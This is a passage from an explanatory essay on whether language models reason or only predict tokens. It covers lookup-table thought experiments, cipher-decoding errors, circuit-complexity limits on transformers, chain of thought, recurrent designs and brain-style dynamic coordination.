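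Many critics replied that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can say that one head would then contain two sets of abilities, and that the English speaker is the wrong one to ask about the Chinese conversation. Neither side can prove its case by imagining the room, partly because the room is hard to imagine. A language model that uses a trillion parameters for every token does about two trillion additions and multiplications per token. A person doing one operation per second would need about 63,000 years to produce a single token.

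Searle accepted the composition argument, that unintelligent neurons can make up an intelligent brain, but he rejected the idea that computation is the right kind of arrangement. He believed that brains produce minds through their biology, and that a program imitating every neuron would no more understand Chinese than a simulated storm would make anyone wet. His argument gives no reason to expect a neural network to behave less intelligently than a person, since it assumes that the Chinese room's answers are perfect.

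### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block devised a thought experiment in 1981 to challenge people who judge intelligence by behaviour alone. A team of researchers with unlimited time and money writes a table containing a good reply to everything a judge could say at each point in a conversation. A machine looks up the conversation so far in the table and prints the stored reply. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that philosophers generally agree that such a machine wouldn't be intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

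The machine's method makes no difference to its replies as long as the conversation stays within the table, but knowing the method helps predict what happens outside it. Block's machine has no reply once a conversation runs longer than its authors planned. For the same reason, a teacher who discovers that a student had the answer key will no longer expect the student to pass a different exam.

No real system could handle a wide range of conversations by looking up stored replies. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 sensible conversations of 100 words, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up only 2 terabytes, so if it replies well to most of what people write, it must be computing most of its replies.

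It could still look up some of them, since language models memorise some passages word for word, though Millière and Buckner note that the models' capacity to memorise is limited.

The same model may use a table for one version of a task and not for another. A Caesar cipher hides a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested how accurately OpenAI's GPT-4o handled the first, second and third letters of such messages. Its accuracy stayed constant across the letters only for ordinary English words moved by three places, which suggests that the model had memorised these conversions.

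In their 2024 paper, Millière and Buckner propose treating lookup as the default explanation for a language model's success and rejecting it only when there is evidence against it. Psychologists who study animals have long treated reflexes and conditioning in a similar way. The rule is sensible for a single test result, but lookup can't explain a model's behaviour as a whole because the table would have to be too large.

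### Levels of explanation

We can know that a network computes its answers without knowing how. David Marr distinguished three kinds of question about any system that processes information, a distinction kripken used against Guest's group. One of Marr's examples was a cash register.

- Computational level: what does the system work out, and why? A cash register adds up prices. Addition is the right operation because, for example, the total shouldn't depend on the order in which the customer puts down the goods.
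- Algorithmic level: how does the system represent the information, and what steps does it take? The register might use decimal digits and carry from right to left, or it might use binary.
- Implementation level: what physical parts carry out the steps? They could be wheels, transistors or the neurons of a shopkeeper adding in her head.

An answer at one level leaves many questions unanswered at the others. Two registers can both add while using different digits, and the same procedure for carrying can be performed by mechanical wheels or in a person's head.

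In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly applies the three levels to language models. Engineers know the training task, the hardware and the matrix multiplications involved, but much less about the representations and procedures in between. Kelly considers "pattern matching" a fair description of the task, but compares treating it as a complete account to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which doesn't explain why the river takes its course. The comparison is fair, but ignorance of the algorithm doesn't favour either side, because the algorithm could turn out to be a general method or a patchwork of shortcuts.

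*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* uses the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a system can't have some mental capacity because its operations can be described in less abstract, more deflationary terms. The same reasoning would show that a piano can't produce harmony, because it only has hammers that hit strings. To make the argument valid, a critic has to add the premise that nothing that works by those operations could have the capacity, and then support that premise. The XOR proof gives this kind of support, because it derives from a low-level description of a threshold unit that no single unit of this kind can compute XOR.

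In their 2026 paper, Millière and Buckner use the same label for a narrower mistake, which is to infer from next-token training that a language model only predicts tokens and therefore can't reason. They object that this overlooks the later training of chatbots and confuses what shaped a system with everything the system does. They accept that some limits follow from a model's design before any training, including proven limits on what a transformer can compute.

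Calling the argument a fallacy doesn't show that its conclusion is false. A piano can produce harmony or noise, and we can't tell which it will produce from a list of its hammers and strings.

A critic who says "just a next-token predictor" also has to explain why the description should stop there. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that one could describe the model at a lower level, as a number cruncher that has nothing to do with words. People call it a next-token predictor instead because training adjusted its numbers to predict words. But developers then adjust the same numbers again to make the model answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning it is also a question answerer.

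They compare this with the history of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. The makers of WD-40, by contrast, developed it to drive water out of machinery. People also use it as a lubricant, but the company hasn't changed the basic product to lubricate better. On this view, repeated redesign for a new use changes what a thing is for. That is a reasonable way to decide what to call a language model, but we can't use it to judge how good the model's advice is.

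They also argue that describing models as next-token predictors can't explain why their abilities differ. Suppose one model can name baseball pitchers from the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg, and another is good at baking but knows nothing about baseball. Both predict the next token, so the difference must have another explanation. A critic could answer that one model read about baseball and the other about baking, which would explain most of the difference, but not why a model answers one new question about baseball well and another badly.

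### What training rewards and what it produces

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says that people who call a language model a next-token predictor are confusing the process that shaped it with what it does inside. He compares training with evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction. Someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about having children, even as a distant goal, and a monk can use a brain that evolved for reproduction to choose celibacy.

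Alexander then makes a closer comparison, between language models and the brain. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by continually predicting what the senses will report next and adjusting itself when it is wrong. If so, people are also predictors at the level of learning. A person who meets a tiger predicts its movements by knowing that tigers pounce, and Alexander expects a language model to rely on similar knowledge about the world. As an example of what can happen inside a model, he cites a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will end. The task is next-token prediction, but the description "it predicts the next token" would not lead one to expect what the researchers found, which is that the model represents positions along the line as points on a twisted curve in six dimensions and compares them by rotating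 the curve.

Alexander's claim that people are predictors in the same sense depends on predictive coding, which is only one theory of the brain, though the comparison with evolution doesn't depend on it. He also doesn't mention that a language model outputs probabilities for the next token, even after training, while a brain's output is mostly bodily movement. But producing one token at a time doesn't limit a model to shallow thinking any more than typing one letter at a time limits a novelist.

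The argument answers the critics less fully than Alexander suggests. He writes that the processes inside both people and AI systems look like "good, normal thinking". The distinction between a model's training and its inner workings shows that this is possible, but the same training could also produce a mass of memorised phrases. Finding out which it produced requires examining the model. Alexander grants that people and AI systems may use different algorithms, and that the differences could matter.

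### Errors that the training task predicts

Critics' best answer is that a low-level description can help predict what a system will get wrong. Evolution helps explain why people crave sugar and have bad backs, though it doesn't determine what a person thinks about. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use these examples to argue that next-word prediction should leave similar traces in language models. They expected models to do better when the correct answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant.

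Decoding a Caesar cipher is such a task, because there is only one right answer and a simple method always finds it. McCoy and colleagues explain their prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | message) is proportional to P(message | answer) × P(answer).

Suppose the correct answer is an odd sentence and one wrong candidate is a common sentence. The coded message fits the odd sentence nine times better, but the common sentence is 100 times more likely to occur in ordinary text. Multiplying fit by likelihood favours the common sentence by 100 to 9, so the model chooses the wrong answer. A model that decoded perfectly would give the common sentence a fit of zero, so it wouldn't matter how common it was. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should make errors as if they did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

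"Embers of Autoregression" reports that, as expected, GPT-4 did better when the correct answer was a likely sentence. It decoded messages with letters shifted 13 places correctly 51% of the time when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. When asked to reverse the order of words, it was correct 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. It also did worse on rare tasks, such as decoding a shift of 12, than on equally simple common ones, such as decoding a shift of 13, which is popular on internet forums. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

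A person who has mastered this method of decoding messages can use it with any shift and any sentence, so someone who knew only that GPT-4 could decode messages would not have predicted these results. The results support the critics' important point that the training task affects even behaviour that has little to do with predicting text. But McCoy and colleagues claim only that some problems are harder for language models than others. They expressly do not claim that models can't solve the harder ones.

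*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model with additional training in reasoning. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared, but it returned when the tasks were harder, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. This is what one would expect if next-token prediction and reasoning training both affect how o1 behaves, so "next-token predictor" is a less useful description of o1 than of GPT-4. Both models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to the systems of 2026.

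These errors aren't proof that a model doesn't reason. Millière and Buckner note that people are also more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable.

The training task also doesn't determine everything about a model's errors. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small language models from Google and Meta random strings of letters and asked what shift had produced them. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, yet every model clearly preferred some shifts to others, and the preferences differed between models. Someone who knew only that the models were all next-token predictors would expect some bias but wouldn't know which.

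It can be hard to tell which failures follow from next-token prediction. In theory, training a system to predict one token doesn't prevent it from planning ahead, though people sometimes assume it does. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so a perfect next-token predictor also has the right probabilities for whole essays. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this to imperfect models. It shows that any test that could distinguish a model's longer passages from real text could be used to improve the model's next-token prediction. So once training has reduced the model's prediction error far enough, such tests can't distinguish its longer passages from its training data.

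In practice, training a model to predict the next token may not teach it to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple planning task in which several paths lead away from one starting point, and the model has to write out the path to a given goal. Training supplies the correct earlier steps, so after the first step the model can do well by following the only way forward. It therefore gets little practice at choosing the right path. Two types of network failed the task for this reason. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training the model to predict several tokens ahead solves the problem.

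Bachmann and Nagarajan identify a specific feature of the training, explain how it causes a failure and show that changing it seems to help. A claim that a design makes a fault unavoidable needs even more support. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) makes such a claim about harmful bias. To establish it, one would have to find bias in today's models and also rule out every remedy that keeps the present design.

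### When "it is only X" is informative

Saying that a machine is "only" some simple mechanism can be informative, because it can change what we should expect the machine to do. If it is only a single threshold unit, it can't compute XOR. If it is only a table of stored answers, we should expect it to fail wherever the table has no entry.

Describing a neural network as "only matrix multiplication" does little to settle whether it is intelligent. The description omits the nonlinearities, and even with them included, it applies equally to a network that translates Chinese and an untrained one that produces gibberish. Likewise, "only neurons firing" describes a person both when solving an equation and when in a deep sleep.

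Whether it is useful to say that a model "is only a next-token predictor" depends on what the speaker infers from it. The description supported a correct prediction that GPT-4 would be worse at decoding messages whose answers were unlikely sentences than those whose answers were likely ones. It would have been a bad reason to predict that GPT-4 couldn't decode messages at all, since GPT-4 decoded about half of those with likely answers.

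## The objection from fixed feed-forward computation

Briggs doesn't say which arrangement of simple parts intelligence needs and a neural network lacks. Other critics do: brains are full of loops, and a transformer's forward pass has none. The visual cortex of primates sends signals sideways and backwards as well as forwards, as van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out in *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020). Written out in steps, the objection is:

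1. A trained transformer has fixed weights and a fixed number of layers.
2. It spends one forward pass on each token.
3. Intelligence requires computation of open-ended length over a changing state.
4. Therefore, a transformer isn't intelligent.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of a standard transformer in use, though it can still adapt to its prompt with fixed weights. But the limits they describe apply to a single pass, and a chatbot runs thousands of passes to write an answer. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) sorts neural networks by whether they carry an internal state from one step to the next. It classes ordinary feed-forward networks as stateless, but puts a transformer that is generating text among the sequence models, because the transformer's computation can be interpreted as recurrent, meaning it runs in a loop.

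### Following a ball under five cups

State tracking means keeping an up-to-date record of a situation that changes step by step. Suppose five cups stand in positions 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup in position 1. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 2 and 5. The ball moves to position 3, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and ends in position 2.

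A system with a loop can do this easily, since it only has to remember one position and update it after each swap. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that many other tasks contain the same problem, including working out what a computer program does, following who holds which coin in a story, and tracking a chess game from moves that give only the starting and destination squares.

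A forward pass receives all the swaps at once, and each layer can do only a limited amount of work. If each layer handled one swap, four swaps would take four layers. Combining swaps in pairs is quicker. The first two swaps move the cup in position 1 to position 5, and the last two move the cup in position 5 to position 2. Combining these results shows that the cup ends in position 2, after two rounds instead of four. Each doubling of the number of swaps adds one round, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds.

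Some problems of this kind need only a fixed number of rounds. If people flip a light switch repeatedly, its final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, and a network can count all the flips at once. Counting doesn't work for the cups, because the order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts in position 1, swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in 2 and 3, moves it to position 3, but the same swaps in reverse order move it to position 2.

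Mathematicians know fixed-depth methods for up to four cups, so order isn't the whole difficulty. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other state-tracking task in the same family can be converted into tracking five or more objects. A fixed-depth method for five cups would therefore solve all of those tasks.

### What one forward pass can compute

Computer scientists describe the limit on a forward pass using circuits of threshold gates, like those in Malach's proof. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if threshold circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the length. The light switch belongs to TC0 because one row of gates can check whether there was at least one flip, at least two flips,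 and so on. A fixed number of further gates can then use the results to determine whether the total is odd.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single forward pass of a transformer can only solve problems in TC0. A transformer's layers mostly compute weighted sums and averages, and a threshold circuit of fixed depth can reproduce each layer. The number of layers is also fixed, so the combined circuit's depth doesn't depend on the length of the text.

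The proof assumes that the number of bits in each of the network's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. That is about enough to number the positions in the text, which takes 20 bits for a million tokens. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything assumed unlimited precision. If the number of bits is fixed, a forward pass is weaker still. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that it then stays within AC0, a smaller class without threshold gates. Circuits in AC0 can't determine whether most of their inputs are 1.

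This does not quite prove that one pass can't follow the cups. The cup problem is among the hardest in a class called NC1. Circuits for this class have two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, much like the pairwise method. If fixed-depth threshold circuits could follow five cups through any number of swaps, such circuits could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most computer scientists believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even proved that any efficiently solvable problem is outside TC0.

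Merrill and Sabharwal add that the limit applies only to long enough inputs and to methods that always give the exact answer. The limit also doesn't apply to a transformer that takes its own output as input.

### How far a fixed number of layers reaches

Merrill and Sabharwal later built the pairwise method into a transformer in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). For n swaps, their design needs 4 × log₂ n + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps, and 80 layers are enough for about 262,000. They give 107 and 440,000, apparently because they don't round up. A network of fixed depth can therefore track the cups through many swaps, but not an unlimited number.

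They also tested whether training finds such a method. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, then measured how far into a sequence the best model of each size stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that distance took about 4.8 more layers. Their fitted line gives about 23 steps for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Doubling the width of a 6-layer network added only about 7 steps.

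In the 2024 experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a one-layer recurrent network handled sequences of every length tested, while transformers needed more layers for longer ones. But the transformers also needed more layers on an easier problem that depends on order but is known to be in TC0. Either transformers can't express everything in TC0, or training has trouble finding a solution that exists, so the theory may not fully explain their failures.

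Tests with cups also need a suitable baseline. Random guessing among five cups is right 20% of the time. But if each swap exchanges two neighbouring cups, and all four neighbouring pairs are equally likely, a ball in position 1 is still there after one swap 75% of the time. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) therefore uses a second baseline, which predicts the ball's position from only its starting position and the number of swaps. A model has to beat this baseline to show that it is combining the swaps. The paper trains models on up to 16 swaps and tests them on up to 32.

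### Unrolling a loop

Extra layers can replace any loop that runs for a limited time. Unrolling a recurrent network means making a copy of it for each time step and feeding each copy's output into the next. The result is a feed-forward network that computes the same thing. If the original has a million connections and runs for 100 steps, the unrolled version has 100 million connections, although the copies share the same million weights.

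If small time steps approximate the brain's continuous activity well enough, some enormous feed-forward network could do whatever a brain does in a minute. The lack of loops therefore can't by itself rule out intelligent behaviour over a limited period.

van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept the equivalence but think it makes recurrence more interesting, because the unrolled network may be far too large to fit in an animal's head or to train on available hardware. A loop can also run for longer when a problem is harder. They describe an image classifier that keeps running until it is confident enough, so it answers quickly for easy images and takes longer over difficult ones. By changing the required confidence, researchers could make this one network roughly match the accuracy of three different feed-forward networks at the same average cost. The saving isn't always available, since a deep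 network can be folded into a loop only if repeating the same operation is useful.

It is useful for the cups, where every swap needs the same kind of update. But unrolling a loop that handles one swap at a time would take 1,024 copies for 1,024 swaps, while the pairwise method takes 10 rounds. The best feed-forward solution may be quite different from an unrolled loop, and much smaller.

Premise 3 looks weaker in this light. If "open-ended" means unlimited, no person meets the requirement, since people have finite lives and many lose track of the ball after a few quick swaps. If it means long enough for the tasks that people actually manage, then whether a given number of layers is enough depends on the task. Depth goes a long way with the cups, but other problems are probably harder. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, solving systems of linear equations is probably beyond a transformer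 even if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. (This relies on another unproved assumption about complexity classes.)

### Writing down intermediate steps

A language model can find the ball over several passes instead of one by writing the ball's position after each swap, in this case 3, 5, 5 and 2. Each position it writes depends only on the previous position and the next swap. There are 5 positions and 10 possible swaps, so the model needs to handle only 50 cases, however long the sequence is.

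Malach's theorem shows how much such a loop adds to a linear predictor, but his predictor needed separate weights for every step. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal work out what a transformer can do with different numbers of intermediate tokens when it uses the same weights at every step and for inputs of every length. The table includes a later improvement to the second row, and n is the input length.

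| Intermediate tokens | Rough number for n = 1,000 | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Track any system with a fixed number of possible states, including the cups |
| Proportional to n² | 1 million | Also determine whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
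| Up to any fixed power of n | No single number | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve efficiently |

The 2023 paper left open whether a logarithmic number of tokens might help slightly, but identified no concrete problem where they would. The 2025 paper gives the tighter limit in the table. In theory, a few words of reasoning therefore add little, while one token per step adds a lot if TC0 and NC1 differ.

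The proof that a transformer can solve every efficiently solvable problem has it imitate a Turing machine. Each token records what the machine wrote at one step and which way its head then moved along the tape. The transformer has no tape, so it must use these records to work out which symbol is under the head. Suppose the head starts on cell 0 and moves right, right and left. Adding up the moves puts it on cell 1. It was last on that cell during the second step, so the transformer uses attention to find the token for that step and reads what the machine wrote there.

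Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs assume a simplified form of attention, which averages over only the highest-scoring positions, and a slight change to how the network rescales its internal numbers. Other results need different assumptions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T intermediate tokens are enough to reproduce any circuit with T gates, even if each of the network's internal numbers has a fixed number of bits. It also reports that writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on combining rearrangements, especially for networks with few layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with standard attention can imitate any Turing machine if they can write for as long as they need.

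So the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if intelligence requires open-ended computation, a system that can keep running passes isn't bound by the limit on each pass. Critics can still object that this may take too many intermediate tokens. If a 1,000-token problem needed a million of them, they would exceed the context window of many models (the amount of text a model can take into account). And as with universal approximation, the theorems don't guarantee that training will find suitable weights.

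### What one token passes to the next

Between tokens, a transformer keeps intermediate results of its computation as well as the words it has written. Each layer stores the values it computed for earlier tokens and can read them when it processes later ones. This store, called the key-value cache, holds far more information than the text itself.

But the cache only passes information up the network. If the model reaches a conclusion in layer 20 while processing one token, layers 21 and above can use it when processing later tokens, but layers 1 to 20 can't. If each update of the ball's position depends on the previous one, the record moves up the network with every swap until no layers are left. In the standard design, information can return to the first layer only through a token that the model writes. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. That is plenty for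 the cups, which have only 120 possible arrangements, but it may be too little for a conclusion that is hard to put into words.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that this one-way flow causes mistakes in ordinary conversation. In their example, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice about footwear for a river bank. When asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, it answered that this was highly likely.

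An earlier study of another Google model, Gemma2-9B, suggests an explanation. The representation of "bank" mixed the two meanings in the early layers and became specific to the river only in deeper layers. That result wasn't available to the early layers when the model processed later words, so their output could still reflect the usual association between banks and cash machines. Mozer and colleagues say that newer models make this kind of mistake much less often, but regard it as a sign of a basic limitation.

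### Is written-out thought a workaround?

Mozer and colleagues agree that chain of thought overcomes the limit on depth, but object that it wastes computation and space in the context window on things that people keep track of unconsciously. They call it a "cop out" for simple inferences. Talking to oneself is reasonable when solving a calculus problem, they write, but it would be odd to need constant reminders of how two characters in a novel are related.

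This is a good efficiency argument for trying other designs. But a system that writes down every step may still behave adaptively, even if it is slow and uses a lot of computation, just as a person who relies on a notebook can.

Some of Mozer and colleagues' evidence also fits their diagnosis poorly. They asked a fast version of Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and say whether it was higher or lower than each guess. It answered "lower" to 60, but later answered "higher" to 70. The earlier answer was still in the text, so the model only had to compare 70 with 60 to avoid the contradiction, which doesn't take many layers. A version that reasons in writing chose 42 and then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. They say the chosen number was part of the model's input. Both versions failed to use available information, and more recurrence wouldn't necessarily have helped.

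Mozer and colleagues also explain why transformers succeed despite the limit. A transformer can reread its whole input, so it can often look up an old fact instead of carrying it along. It can also track the parts of a situation separately, for example by updating two people's locations independently.

### Recurrent transformers

Researchers have proposed many ways to build loops into the transformer itself. Mozer and colleagues classify them by where the loop runs and by how many input tokens the model reads for each turn of the loop. Some of the main types are:

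| Where the loop runs | Example | Can it track a changing state indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|
| Through the same layers several times, with all tokens processed together | Looped transformer | No, the record still moves up the layers |
| From one token to the next within a layer | Mamba, DeltaNet | Depends on how the layer updates its state |
| From deep layers back to early ones, once per token | Feedback transformer | Yes |
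| From deep layers back to early ones, once per block of tokens | Recurrent memory transformer | Yes, from block to block |
| From deep layers back to early ones, several times per token | Latent-thought models such as Coconut | Some can |

A latent-thought model feeds its internal activations back to its input instead of turning them into a token, so each step can pass on more information than a single token holds.

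The main obstacle to such loops is training. A standard transformer can process every token of a training text at the same time, because the correct earlier tokens are already known. If early layers need the result from deep layers at the previous token, the model has to process the tokens one at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff, and they speculate that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

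State-space models such as Mamba carry a running state from token to token, but update it with a rule simple enough to compute for many tokens at once. Merrill and colleagues proved that this simplicity keeps the common versions within TC0, so they are no better than transformers at tracking shuffled cups over arbitrarily long sequences. A small change removes this limit: letting each input determine a full matrix for updating the state. With that change, a single layer learned to combine rearrangements of five objects at every sequence length tested.

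This version can still be trained largely in parallel, because the matrices can be multiplied in pairs, just as the swaps can be combined in pairs. Mozer and colleagues say that indefinite tracking with an arbitrary update rule rules out parallel training, but this doesn't apply here because the cups have so few arrangements. Mozer and colleagues also mention newer designs, including RWKV-7, that track state better than ordinary transformers and are competitive as language models.

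Looped transformers reuse layers to get more depth from the same weights, though their depth is still limited. The 2025 design by Merrill and Sabharwal repeats a block of 8 layers and then runs 9 final layers. To follow 1,000 swaps, it runs the block 10 times, which gives 89 layers of computation from the weights of 17. For the one-way street problem with 1,000 junctions, a similar design needs 38 layers of computation, but it also needs a billion blank tokens as working space. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can perform any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, with no more iterations.

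These numbers describe networks designed on paper, and trained ones may do worse. But according to Mozer and colleagues, developers have turned existing transformers into looped ones with a little extra training, and several methods improve reasoning by repeating some of a trained model's layers with no extra training. Mozer and colleagues think this works because neighbouring layers represent information in similar ways, so a layer can use its own output as input. A critic who objects only to the missing loop would have to drop that objection for models with a full loop from deep layers to early ones, even if those models behaved no more intelligently than today's chatbots.

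## Dynamic coordination in brains and in transformers

Brain cells adjust their influence on one another from moment to moment, in response to each other and to what is happening around the body. A transformer's parts would not work together in this way, even with a loop. Some critics think intelligence needs this adjustment, and that a token predictor lacks it however many steps it takes.

### Coordination among neurons

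*Dynamic coordination in brain and mind* (Phillips, von der Malsburg and Singer, 2010) defines coordinating interactions as those that produce a coherent and relevant overall pattern of activity while each of the coordinated activities keeps its own identity and function. In an orchestra, for example, a violinist adjusts her timing and loudness to the oboe but keeps playing the violin part. Coordination is dynamic when it arises from moment to moment to suit the current situation. The paper concentrates on coordination that organises itself across the brain, though it also discusses central executive processes.

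A brain can't prepare a separate response for every combination of things it might meet. Singer writes in a later volume, *The Neocortex*, that the relations between features define a "virtually infinite" space of possible objects. Even 1,000 features can form about 8 trillion groups of five, roughly a hundred times the number of neurons in a human brain.

In 1989, Charles Gray, Singer and colleagues reported the best-known example of such coordination, in the visual cortex of cats. A neuron there responds to edges in one small part of the visual field. They recorded from pairs of sites that respond to non-overlapping parts. When one long bar of light swept across both parts, the neurons at the two sites fired in synchrony. The synchrony was weaker with two short bars moving in the same direction, and it disappeared when the bars moved in opposite directions. Each neuron still signalled the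 edge in its own part of the field, and the timing seemed to signal whether the two edges belonged to one object.

Later evidence for this interpretation is mixed. Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner (2003) showed monkeys two overlapping striped patterns, which can look like one moving pattern or two sliding across each other. Neurons in a cortical area that processes motion were no more synchronised in one case than in the other. Synchrony may therefore be a side effect of how neurons are connected.

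A better established mechanism is gain modulation, in which one signal scales a neuron's response to another signal. Some neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys respond to light at a particular place on the retina, but the strength of the response depends on where the eyes are pointing. Other neurons could combine many such responses to compute where the light is relative to the head.

### The Watt governor

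The philosopher Tim van Gelder drew a more radical conclusion from the way parts adjust to each other, suggesting in a 1995 article that the mind might resemble a steam engine's governor more than a computer. The engine turns the governor, a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine again.

At a steady speed, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical for which

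cos θ = g / (l × s²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and s is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. Arms half a metre long hang at about 38° when s is 5 and at about 57° when s is 6. The engine's speed determines the angle, and through the valve the angle determines the speed, both at once and without a break. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and move the valve. Van Gelder thought that cognition might likewise consist of quantities that continuously influence one another, which differential equations describe better than a list of steps.

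Electronic governors follow the list of steps many times a second, and they also keep engines steady. An observer who sees only the engine's speed might not be able to tell which kind of governor it has. Not everyone agrees that the mechanical governor contains no representations, since one can derive its equations by treating it as a device that has a model of the engine and acts to reduce its prediction errors.

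The dynamical view by itself also doesn't exclude language models. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, which includes a language model that adds tokens to a text one at a time. Randall Beer, who has built dynamical models of simple agents for decades, accepts that this mathematical idea is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, he combines it with ideas about embodiment, neuroscience and an agent's situation in its environment. In *Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, a note updated in January 2026, a writer trained in nonlinear dynamics welcomes dynamical models of cognition but is suspicious of enthusiasts who think they rule out the traditional accounts.

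Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, take from Beer a picture of an agent and its surroundings continually adapting to each other, so that nobody can separate learning from behaving. This gives critics something more specific to say than that brains are dynamical and computers aren't. We can break the complaint down into five things that brains have and transformers may lack:

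- Context-dependent routing: the situation determines how strongly one part influences another.
- Two-way influence: if one part affects another, the second can affect the first.
- Self-sustained activity: the system stays active when nothing comes in.
- Real-time coupling: the system and its surroundings affect each other as events happen.
- Lasting change: experience alters how the system behaves from then on.

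### Attention as routing

A transformer's attention is a form of context-dependent routing. Three trained matrices convert each token's list of numbers into three new lists, called the query, key and value. To update a token, the network multiplies its query by the key of each token so far, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It then uses the softmax, the same formula that turns token scores into probabilities, to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The result is the weighted average of the values.

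Suppose a two-word text ends in "bank", and each word has two numbers, one for its connection with water and one for its connection with money. "River" is (2, 0), "savings" is (0, 2), "the" is (0, 0) and "bank" is (1, 1). For simplicity, suppose also that the three matrices leave these numbers unchanged. In "river bank", the score for "river" is 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2, and the score of "bank" with itself is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, so each word has a weight of 50%. In "the bank", the scores are 0 and 2, so the weights are 12% and 88%.

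| Text | Weight of first word | Weight of "bank" | New numbers for "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| river bank | 50% | 50% | (1.5, 0.5) |
| savings bank | 50% | 50% | (0.5, 1.5) |
| the bank | 12% | 88% | (0.88, 0.88) |

The water meaning of "bank" is three times as strong as the money meaning after "river", but the two are equally strong after "the". The first word's influence changes from row to row even though the trained matrices stay the same. In a linear regression, by contrast, an input's weight does not depend on the other inputs.

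This example refutes the claim that a trained transformer's parts always influence one another in fixed proportions. Attention also resembles gain modulation, since the context scales how much the value of "river" counts without changing the value itself. Real transformers use thousands of numbers per token, most of them without convenient labels, and run many attention calculations in parallel in each layer. Whether the resulting pattern is coherent and relevant, as Phillips and colleagues require of coordination, depends on how training has set the matrices.

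### Fast weights

In 1981, von der Malsburg complained that the weights of artificial networks stay fixed while the networks run. He proposed that a connection's strength should be the product of a slowly changing weight and a rapidly changing one. According to *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025), early networks of this kind had no way to learn how their fast weights should change. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system in which one network learns to write the fast weights of another. These change with every input, while the first network's own slow weights change only during training.

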